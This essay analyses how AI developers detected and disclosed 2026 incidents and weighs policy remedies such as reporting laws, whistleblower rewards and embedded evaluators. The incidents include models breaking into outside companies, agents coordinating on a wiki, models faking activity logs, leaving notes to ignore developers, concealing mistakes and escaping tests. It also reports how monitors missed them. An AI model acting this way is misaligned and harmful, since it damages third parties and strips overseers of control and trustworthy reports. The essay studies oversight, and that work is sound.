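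The two kinds of concern may have reinforced each other in September 2026. In a poll that Lichtenberg cites, 77% of respondents were worried about rising electricity rates, and he thinks anger over data centres made people readier to listen to Coxon. Some hazards also raise both kinds of concern. Cybercrime was one of the London respondents' most common choices in 2024, and two years later insiders cited models that hacked companies without being asked to as one of their main reasons for fearing a loss of control.

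## How AI developers detected and disclosed incidents in 2026

In 2026, several companies' AI models broke into other organisations' computers during tests, or posted on websites without being asked to. The developers and victims have published many of the dates, so readers can work out how long each stage of a warning took. A report of a break-in comes too late for the victim, but it can still serve as a warning to other developers whose models may be doing the same.

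A blank cell in the table means no source gives the date. If a source gives only a month, the lag is a range.

| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed, and when | When those affected learned | When the public learned | Lag from incident to public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models enter Hugging Face's systems | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July; OpenAI, 19–20 July | 20 July, that OpenAI's models did it | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | 5 days; 10 for OpenAI's role |
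| OpenAI agents fill a German wiki with posts | May–June | Outside researchers, late August; OpenAI, weeks before 4 September | | 4 September | 14–18 weeks |
| Three break-ins by Anthropic models | From April | Anthropic, searching old logs, 24 July | 27 July, for two of the three | 30 July | 13–17 weeks for the earliest |
| A fourth Anthropic break-in | January | Anthropic, searching old logs, August | | 9 September | 32–36 weeks |
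| Unauthorised actions in the UK AI Security Institute's tests | July | The institute | | 4 August | Under 5 weeks |
| Anthropic model sends a false tip to Philadelphia police | July | | | 9 October | 10–14 weeks |
| OpenAI's six disclosures | From October 2025 | | | 16 September | 46–50 weeks for the earliest |
| Meta model hacks another company | | | | By 10 August | |
| Google models enter three companies' systems | | | | September | |

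No developer in the table is known to have caught its model breaking into an outside organisation during the break-in. The lags probably also understate the usual delay, because the recent incidents on record are mostly those found quickly. An incident in August 2026 that takes eight months to find, for example, will not come to light until April 2027.

### Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI did

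Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. On 16 July it disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems, but it did not know which model was behind the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether its own data was affected.

OpenAI found out on 20 July that its models were responsible. The day before, a monitoring tool had flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's network. When staff investigated, they found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July and wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally" (OpenAI, 2026).

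That was accurate about the alert of 19 July, but it left out several earlier signs, which OpenAI described five weeks later in a technical report. Around 26 May, more than six weeks before the break-in, an internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission and one agent leaving messages for others. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, a monitoring tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to agents taking a hacking test and advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after a server failed, responders found that agents had taken control of it. The responders took the server offline and made repairs. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents were on the internet again.

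OpenAI's staff noticed the hazard in time, but did not think the evidence was strong enough to stop. One likely reason is that probing a network looks normal during a hacking test. Information also failed to reach the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. OpenAI says they did not realise in early July that the agents had a message board, or what it meant, although another team had seen agents using one in May. A warning was similarly lost between departments at Babcock & Wilcox before the Three Mile Island accident.

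OpenAI concedes that "with the benefit of hindsight" some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. Judging the on-call staff fairly would require knowing how many similar alerts had been false alarms. But the alert of 5 July was different because by then responders had evidence that agents had taken over a server. The company still restarted the tests within two days.

### What Anthropic found in its old logs

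Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search that began on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic looked through 141,006 test runs, stopped all its hacking tests the same day, and by 24 July had found three incidents in which a model had entered a real organisation's systems. The earliest dated from April. A testing company that Anthropic worked with had left the test machines connected to the internet without either company realising.

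Anthropic reached two of the three affected organisations on 27 July, and they had not detected the break-ins either. In one incident, outside security systems caught a malicious package that the model had uploaded to a public software library. The library removed it after about an hour, by which time 15 real systems had run it. The library's staff did not know the package came from an AI company's test until Anthropic told them.

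Anthropic told the victims three days after it found the incidents, and told the public after six days. OpenAI told Hugging Face one day after the alert of 19 July, and told the public after two days. In these cases nearly all the delay came before anyone at the developer recognised what had happened, so a legal deadline that starts when the company becomes aware of an incident would have made little difference.

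Because Anthropic moved quickly, its first search missed a fourth incident, from January. The company disclosed it in its second account, published on 9 September. Staff had found it in August while collecting records for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, including many that had nothing to do with hacking tests. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and a second scan found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

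Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment, because the models had said they believed they were in a simulation. By September it thought the models had been reckless and disregarded good evidence that their surroundings were real. It admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based only on what the model said. Reporting early was still the right choice, because the victims needed to know that someone had entered their systems, whatever the cause. But the July explanation was also more flattering to Anthropic, and outsiders had to rely on it for six weeks.

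It isn't clear that Anthropic would now catch every such case as it happened. When it tested its newer monitors on the old incidents, the ones that can block a model's actions in real time reliably caught them. Another kind, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the most worrying case, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

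Anthropic would probably have found these incidents much later, or never, if OpenAI had not gone public first. OpenAI's announcement had itself followed Hugging Face's. Other disclosures came soon after. On 10 August, OECD's *AI Models Cause Security Breaches, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026) listed Meta beside OpenAI and Anthropic, and in September The Indian Express reported Google's case in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*. Companies, like the people in Caviola and colleagues' studies, may be more willing to warn once others have. A simpler explanation is that developers learned from each disclosure what to search for.

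The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, was quicker than most. On 4 August it said it had documented 19 actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in its July tests, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The institute has no model to sell, and it also had more reason to watch closely because, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it had deliberately given the model internet access in its most serious case.

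### The German wiki

OpenAI had more trouble with an incident it did not regard as a security breach. In May and June, its agents posted on DseWiki, a German wiki for programmers, and used it to exchange messages. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade and then received roughly 17,000 posts. Other counts range from 15,000 to nearly 20,000.

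Stan (2026) reports in *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* that two outside researchers found the posts by searching the open web, which required no access to OpenAI's records. No monitoring system led to the discovery. The findings came out on 4 September, and OpenAI confirmed its role the next day.

By then OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the wiki incident for weeks. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that they kept it hidden while they dealt with the aftermath of the Hugging Face incident. If so, they probably knew about it when OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August. A spokesperson said the company's legal team had not discouraged an investigation.

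OpenAI said it had treated the wiki as a case of misalignment, meaning its models had behaved in ways it did not intend, and had already published similar cases. The Hugging Face case, by contrast, was a security incident, for which companies have established procedures. OpenAI added that neither it nor other AI developers had a clear standard for reporting misalignment. The Next Web accepts much of this explanation because a nearly abandoned wiki full of messages does not fit easily into the categories of the EU's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed.

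The lack of a standard explains why OpenAI had no duty to report the incident, but not why it chose to keep quiet. Although the direct harm was small, the incident was important evidence because it showed that agents were coordinating on a stranger's website two months before a group of them broke into Hugging Face. A company that reports only incidents that hurt somebody will leave out the ones that could serve as early warnings.

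### Reasons for delay, and the replies

A false tip to the Philadelphia police led to a similar dispute. In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent invented information to a police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic disclosed this on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, along with other unintended actions on real websites, and described the overall impact as minimal. The police system had marked the tip as spam. But according to Fortune's October article *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

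Anthropic is probably right that the tip did little damage. But the police have the better argument about the delay, because Anthropic could not know how a police force would handle the tip until it asked. A detective who took the tip seriously could have spent two months following a false lead in a murder case.

In *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, gave two general reasons for the company's late disclosures. Chen said that OpenAI had lacked the controls to catch such incidents and that its models had advanced faster than it expected. The six incidents, disclosed on 16 September, included models concealing mistakes and using a public website to share files against instructions. In October 2025 and again in January, models had uploaded data to public sites without asking the user. OpenAI therefore took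 up to eleven and a half months to report the October incident, which may have exposed a user's data.

Critics doubt that developers will report enough voluntarily. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, told Fortune (2026) that American transparency laws would not cover events like the wiki incident and that "voluntary disclosure has its limits". Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) published a letter on 9 September complaining about the outside review of the Hugging Face incident. The nonprofits METR and Redwood Research had carried out the review, but OpenAI had reportedly given them data on only one week of the agents' activity. Reviewers with such limited data can check the company's account of that week, but they can't find an incident in May. Anthropic's agreement with METR that month was broader and covered records from outside the period of the known incidents.

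More cases from the summer emerged later in September. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had exceeded their instructions on several federal websites, and that the company had warned the agencies involved. In one case the agents took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that the company's review had "not been as fast as we would have liked".

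### Tens of thousands of incidents

On 26 September Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents from recent months. Its anonymous sources thought the total could grow much larger. Many of the incidents were not yet public.

An "incident" here is any case in which a model did something that outside evaluators would consider problematic. This includes both failed and successful attempts to get past a safeguard, and events in internal tests as well as in the real world. In some of the tests, staff were trying to provoke bad behaviour so they could fix it. Most of the incidents are not known to have caused real-world harm.

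The incident count depends heavily on how many tests the companies run. Anthropic found that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs of a test that was impossible to complete without escaping. If a company made a million test runs and models did something problematic in 2% of them, it would have 20,000 incidents, even if none affected anyone outside the company.

How an incident is defined affects the count just as much. Anthropic's first search found that six of 141,006 runs led to break-ins, or about 1 in 23,500. According to Digital Trends' *AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI were caught breaking the rules again*, the UK institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 122 runs, or about one for every six runs. The institute counted any unauthorised action on the live internet, while Anthropic counted only break-ins at real organisations, and most of Anthropic's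 runs probably had no internet access, so the gap doesn't mean the institute's models behaved thousands of times worse.

The figure of "tens of thousands" is therefore poor evidence of how much harm AI models have done. It is better evidence that developers publish only a small selection of cases, which they choose themselves. Some people at OpenAI told Axios that they regard the Hugging Face incident as a one-off and expect later disclosures to be less severe. Other executives and safety researchers had limited confidence that companies could prevent all such behaviour. Outsiders would need the incidents sorted by severity, and the number of test runs, to check either view.

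### OpenAI's reporting process

OpenAI already had a route for staff to raise concerns inside the company, which OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) set out in January. The process it announced on 16 September is meant to get incidents out to the public. As Fried and Sabin describe it, any employee can flag a suspected case of misalignment, and the safety and alignment teams review it and assign it to one of three tracks:

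- Cases that are ready for disclosure become public within six business days.
- Cases that need a minor investigation become public within 12 business days.
- Cases that need a larger investigation, usually complex ones that involve other organisations, take longer.

OpenAI says it will lean towards disclosure when unsure how significant an incident is, and may publish a first notice before an investigation ends. It also says security, legal obligations or the need to let another company fix a flaw first can delay the details. Employees who think an incident should be public but are overruled can take the matter to senior leadership.

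This would help with incidents that staff know about but nobody publishes. If someone had flagged the wiki incident and the reviewers had put it on the 12-day track, OpenAI might have reported it before outsiders did. But incidents that affect other organisations, which matter most to outsiders, will usually go on the slowest track. The appeal also stays inside the company. In the wiki case, senior leaders were reportedly the people keeping quiet, so appealing to them might have achieved nothing.

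The deadlines don't help with incidents that staff miss or misjudge. For those, OpenAI promised separate rules in its technical report, which will define the behaviour that staff must escalate and who may stop a test. Under such rules, the alert of 27 June might have gone to somebody more senior than the on-call staff, though that person might not have stopped the test.

### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

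OpenAI has sometimes acted on what its staff found before outsiders forced it to. In July it said it had paused its staff's use of a model because of incidents during that use. It then added safeguards, which caught considerably more of the model's misbehaviour.

The clearest example is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October. By late August the company was delaying the release while it re-examined its safety practices, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The Astra models had shown signs of trouble for some time. OpenAI's tests had found that Astra's written reasoning revealed much less about possible misbehaviour than before, Fortune reported. One of the six incidents involved an unreleased Astra model that had left itself notes to ignore its developers' messages.

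Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had dropped the release of a new model after internal safety tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

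OpenAI's managers accepted a commercial loss because of a test result, whereas Thiokol's managers had overruled their engineers. The loss was limited, since a successor was on sale within about two months. OpenAI's managers were also under unusual pressure. State attorneys general were investigating the Hugging Face incident, and the company had paused training of its latest models days earlier, for the second time in three months. It is hard to know whether the same test results would have stopped a release without that pressure.

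Withholding a model from release protects only the people who would have used it. The model that caused most of the damage at Hugging Face was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

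## Arrangements that do not depend on volunteers

Outsiders learned of the 2026 incidents mostly because a company chose to publish, a researcher happened to search the right website, or an employee talked to a journalist. Several arrangements could make warnings depend less on such choices, though each would improve only some of the five steps from hazard to response.

| Arrangement | Steps it repairs | Who still has to act |
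|---|---|---|
| Legal duty to report incidents | Getting the message outside the organisation | The company, once it has recognised an incident |
| Protection and awards for whistleblowers | Speaking | An employee willing to take a risk |
| Confidential reports of near misses | Speaking, and noticing at other companies | Many employees, at little risk |
| Evaluators inside the company | Noticing, judging the evidence, getting the message out | An outsider whose job it is |
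| Regular staff polls | Speaking | Staff, by answering a question |
| Danger limits fixed in advance | Judging the evidence, being heeded | Whoever takes the measurement |

### Duties to report

California's SB 53 sets reporting deadlines of 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency, but only for "critical safety incidents". New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours, and Illinois has passed a similar law. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that all three states define these incidents identically. Three of the four kinds of incident count only if someone has already been harmed.

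The fourth kind covers a model that deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and it must show "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena doubted that the break-in at Hugging Face met every condition. It probably met the condition about tests, because the test involved was meant to measure hacking rather than deception. But the break-in injured nobody and did limited financial damage, and in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

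The evaluators METR and Redwood Research later found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. That looks a lot like deception, but they discovered it only because OpenAI had let investigators in. A law that requires a report only after someone has established such facts will miss many cases in which a report would have helped establish them.

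At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. The state's first annual report on incidents is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

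Later that month OpenAI, which had once opposed SB 53, asked California to extend it to models in training or testing. It wanted the law to cover any conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). That would include the Hugging Face break-in, but probably not the German wiki, where agents posted on an open site, or the unauthorised internet access that OpenAI's staff saw in May. The change would therefore help victims more than it would improve early warning.

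Arnold and Llerena would instead require companies to report anything likely to change the government's understanding of the risks, such as unexpected behaviour or a security failure. A company could send a short notice first and the details after it had dealt with the problem. They also warn that if the duty to report depends on a company's own risk assessments, those assessments need minimum standards, because otherwise the company could avoid reporting by assessing less.

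The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that the EU's reporting rules may not reach the unreleased model that carried out most of the break-in. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month.

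California's attorney general has announced an investigation of the OpenAI hack, and Alabama's has sent the company a subpoena, Axios reported. The penalties under California's SB 53 are small, at up to $1 million per violation, according to the National Law Review. The law defines large developers as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so even the smallest of them takes in more than $1 million a day.

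SB 53 reports are also largely secret. They are exempt from California's public-records law, and according to LAist, even the copies sent to legislators and the governor may omit what companies call trade secrets. The annual report will be anonymous, so the public won't learn which models were involved, as Johnson (2025) noted for the news site CalMatters. Secrecy may make companies more willing to report, but a report that only the state sees can't help another developer whose models have the same fault. Arnold and Llerena want governments to be able to warn such developers.

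Defenders of SB 53 see it as a way to gather evidence before writing stricter rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that acting early may entrench bad policies, while waiting leaves people exposed. It calls the law a "critical first step", but says California must ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Events in the summer of 2026 support that criticism, since the law did not require a report of the most important AI incident to date. Even a broader reporting duty could not make developers notice incidents sooner, and most of the longest lags occurred because incidents were noticed late.

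### Protection and rewards for people who speak

SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed the group. The final law covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It leaves out contractors, as well as engineers in other roles who come across a danger by chance.

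The danger must be "specific and substantial" and stem from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Employees need only reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, but it isn't clear whether a 5% chance of catastrophe would count as substantial. They can report it to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone in the company with power to investigate. The law does not protect employees who go to the press. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

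Other Californian employees have some protection if they report a suspected breach of the law, but this is little help if the danger they want to report breaks no law. The "Right to Warn" signatories complained about this gap in 2024.

The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill much of this gap across the United States. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with colleagues from both parties. The bill would protect employees and contractors who report that a company has failed to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if the company has broken no law. Workers who suffered retaliation could seek their jobs back and twice the pay they lost. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to introduce it again.

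In November 2025, the European Commission's AI Office opened an online channel where people can anonymously report suspected breaches of the AI Act and answer follow-up questions. EU protection against retaliation has covered these reports since August 2026. The channel is for breaches, so an employee worried about something the Act allows has a weaker case.

Rewards go further than protection because they also give people a reason to speak. If the reward for a true alarm equals the penalty for a false one, for example, an expert would warn when the danger seems at least 50% likely. Raising the reward to nine times the penalty would lower that threshold to 10%.

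The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) runs the best-known scheme for paying whistleblowers. When a tip leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the SEC pays the person who sent it 10–30% of the money collected. By September 2024 it had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people, an average of about $5 million each, though a single award in 2023 accounted for $279 million. In the 2024 fiscal year it received about 25,000 tips, more than 14,000 of them from two people, and made awards to 47 people. Excluding the tips from those two people, it made roughly one award for every 230 tips, although most awards relate to tips from earlier years.

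An average award would compensate many AI researchers for losing their shares. But the SEC pays for information about breaches of securities law, so a researcher would qualify only if the company had, for example, misled investors about safety. The scheme would be hard to copy for AI dangers because most warnings lead to no fine that could be shared. Even 30% of the maximum SB 53 penalty would be $300,000. A fund for AI warnings would need another source of money, such as a levy on developers, and somebody would have to decide which warnings deserved payment before any harm had happened.

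### Confidential reports of near misses

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the space agency NASA responded in 1976 with the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew use it to report mistakes and dangerous situations to NASA, which cannot fine anyone or take away a licence. NASA's analysts may telephone the person for details. They then remove the person's name and any other identifying details from the report. They also send out alerts about hazards that other people need to know about.

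In return, the FAA waives fines and suspensions for people who unintentionally broke a rule and sent a report within ten days. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents. A pilot who has strayed from the assigned altitude is therefore better off reporting the mistake than keeping quiet, while most experts with bad news face the opposite incentive.

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System receives about 100,000 reports a year and has collected more than two million. NASA says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. The volume is strong evidence that people will speak up when they risk little by doing so, but the evidence that the system saves lives is much weaker. Flying has become far safer since the system began in 1976, but training, radar and cockpit warning equipment also improved, and the whole country got the system at once, so there was no comparison group. NASA cautions that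 the number of reports can't be used to measure how common a problem is, because people choose whether to report it.

In 2026, AI developers had a problem much like United's. Anthropic searched its old test logs only after OpenAI's announcement in July, although one of its own break-ins dated from January. If someone at OpenAI had sent a confidential report to a neutral host in May, the host could have advised every developer, without naming OpenAI, to check its test machines.

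People who report problems would be harder to protect in AI than in aviation. Thousands of pilots fly the same aircraft, but only a few companies train frontier models, and perhaps ten people run a particular test, so a detailed report could identify its author even without a name. AI researchers also have more to fear from their employers than from a regulator, so a promise of immunity would have to bind the employer and override confidentiality agreements. An organization hosting the reports could reduce the risk of identification by publishing only the technical lesson, such as an instruction to check whether test machines can reach public software libraries.

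### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator with access like an employee's and some right to publish what they find. Because the assessor's job is to look for hazards, this arrangement could improve the first steps as well as the later ones.

In October 2026 Anthropic gave such access to a team from METR. The team's six members have company equipment and space in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive material but cannot veto their reports, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators need to be expert and independent, which rules out holding shares in the company. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture,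 but gives evaluators other than METR less access and more limited rights to publish.

In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced in November that it had agreements with four embedded assessors (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Staff may have access to a new model only about six weeks before the public does, so even a short delay could use up most of the lead time.

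Outsiders with good access find things that insiders have missed. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking a subset of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and discovered several new vulnerabilities. One employee each from METR and Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI, with similar results, which METR published in October. Neither exercise depended on anyone at either company being worried enough to speak up.

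However, assessors can investigate only what their terms allow. For their August report on the Hugging Face incident, METR and Redwood agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards had been or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. Mission Local says they could look at the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. That period is longer than the week mentioned in Senator Blumenthal's letter, but it excludes May. The terms therefore ruled out a public answer on whether OpenAI's managers had ignored a warning.

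SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required an outside audit every year. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, believes it would also have covered the Hugging Face incident. He has an interest in saying so, and an annual audit could easily have missed agents that escaped in May. But auditors with a legal right to be there would not have had to negotiate with OpenAI over which questions they could ask.

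Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few staff, and because Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Similar ties might disqualify an accountant from auditing a company.

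METR can hire more easily now that it has raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Its closeness to the companies is harder to fix because few people have the skills the work requires. For example, one contributor to *Trust but Verify* has since joined the California office that receives incident reports, and another has joined Anthropic. METR's willingness to criticise Anthropic in print is some evidence of independence, though nobody can tell how much harsher an evaluator with no ties to the company would have been.

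The most serious of the three objections is that embedded evaluators lack authority. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank supervisor works for the state, and the bank cannot ask the supervisor to leave. METR does have one advantage, which is that its reports can be public, while a bank supervisor's are normally confidential.

### What METR could establish about Anthropic

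Two of METR's assessments in autumn 2026 show how much outsiders can learn. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) checked Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

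| | October review | November assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Anthropic's internal risk report | Test scores of unreleased models, training data, interviews with researchers |
| Anthropic's rights | To veto or redact | To redact |
| What Anthropic removed | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The reviewers did not yet have employee-like access for the October review. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because its models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

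Outsiders who read only the internal report could therefore find gaps in the company's argument and tell the public that the private evidence looked worse. They could not search for evidence that the company had missed or left out. They were also not confident that their methods would have detected a higher risk, so their agreement offers limited reassurance. Suppose such a review would detect a serious risk half the time when one existed, and wrongly report one 5% of the time when none did. If a serious risk seemed 10% likely beforehand, a favourable verdict would lower that probability only to about 5.5%.

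METR saw much more for the November assessment. Between 12 August and 29 October it examined internal records and questioned researchers, though Anthropic could refuse individual requests and METR did not ask to try the unreleased models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic had told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In its private report, Anthropic put the central estimate just below two and said that exceeding two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. The public statement was accurate but gave readers little indication of how close the figure was to two.

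Most of the METR team judged that by October Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times. Readers could not check this judgement, and METR acknowledged that they had to rely on it "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

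That concern is reasonable, since helping every developer speed up could be dangerous. It is a reason to keep the details from competitors, but not from every outsider. Anthropic could show the same evidence to a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute, which could then say publicly whether it agreed with METR. METR's right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and which conclusions depended on them, was also valuable. Without it, readers might have assumed the published evidence was complete.

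The comparison suggests that better access can lead to more redaction, because evaluators then see more that the company wants to hide. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on an earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, said that the companies had made no redactions that mattered to its conclusions beyond those it noted.

### Asking all the staff

A company can also survey its employees regularly and anonymously, rather than wait for one of them to come forward. Caviola and colleagues found that anonymity makes people more willing to warn. Publishing the results would let worried employees see how many coworkers agree with them, so that nobody has to speak up first.

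The polls tried so far have been poor evidence. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey revealed little about risk because of its sample size, the framing of its questions and doubts about the answers' calibration. In October, Anthropic's staff used emoji reactions in an office chat to estimate how much faster the best internal model made their work. The average answer was about 12 times, while METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. These figures measure different things, since an experiment that takes minutes to write may still wait days for computing time. Anyone who used the poll to judge the company's progress would therefore have been badly misled.

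Questions about what people have seen should work better than questions that require a forecast. A poll could include the question, "In the past three months, have you seen a model act outside its permissions in a way the company has not disclosed?" Somebody at OpenAI could have answered yes to this in June.

Employees may not trust a promise of anonymity from the company that holds their shares. Randomised response can protect them even if somebody reads every answer. Each person secretly flips a coin, says yes if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails, so a yes doesn't reveal that person's true answer. If 60% of 400 employees say yes, about 50 percentage points come from people whose coins landed heads. The other 10 come from the half who answered truthfully, so the true answer is yes for about 20% of employees. This estimate has a margin of error of about 10 percentage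 points either way, compared with 4 for an ordinary poll of the same size.

A company could still choose questions that would make it look good, or its managers could hint that bad results would hurt the share price. An outside body should therefore run the poll, keep the wording the same each time and publish the response rate. It should not publish results for very small teams, where a unanimous answer would reveal what everyone had said. Even a well-run poll would miss a danger that the whole company had come to regard as normal, because it would measure only what staff had noticed.

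### Limits fixed before the work begins

Kent proposed setting danger limits for risky experiments before anyone has a result to defend. If a company sets its limits the same way, an employee only has to show that a measurement has passed the limit, rather than persuade a manager that the evidence is strong enough.

Anthropic has an early warning threshold for the risk that AI will automate the company's research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. A threshold gives little warning if the company and its evaluator can disagree about whether a model has crossed it.

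Better measurement would help, but some uncertainty will remain. In its main analysis of benchmark scores, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Under other assumptions, most of which fitted the data about equally well, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. A company that had promised to act when the rate doubled could have found a respectable analysis to support either acting or waiting. One solution is for the company to act at a lower measured rate, such as 1.4 if that could easily mean a true rate of 2.

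The company should also say in advance what it will do and who may grant an exception. NASA's constraint on shuttle launches failed because the manager responsible for the boosters could keep waiving it. An outside body could hold that power instead, or the company could be required to announce every waiver publicly before going ahead.

Developers object that nobody knows enough to set the right limits years ahead, and that a bad limit could stop useful work or miss a new danger. Both risks are real, and companies will sometimes need to revise a limit. They can do so between models and explain why, but revising a limit just after a model has exceeded it would defeat its purpose.

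### Leaks, overload and cost

Every outsider who sees a company's secrets is another person thieves can target. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys to public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. But six evaluators working on company equipment add little to the risk a developer already takes with its own staff. A government database of incidents from every company would be a more attractive target, which is a good reason to leave out technical details an attacker could use.

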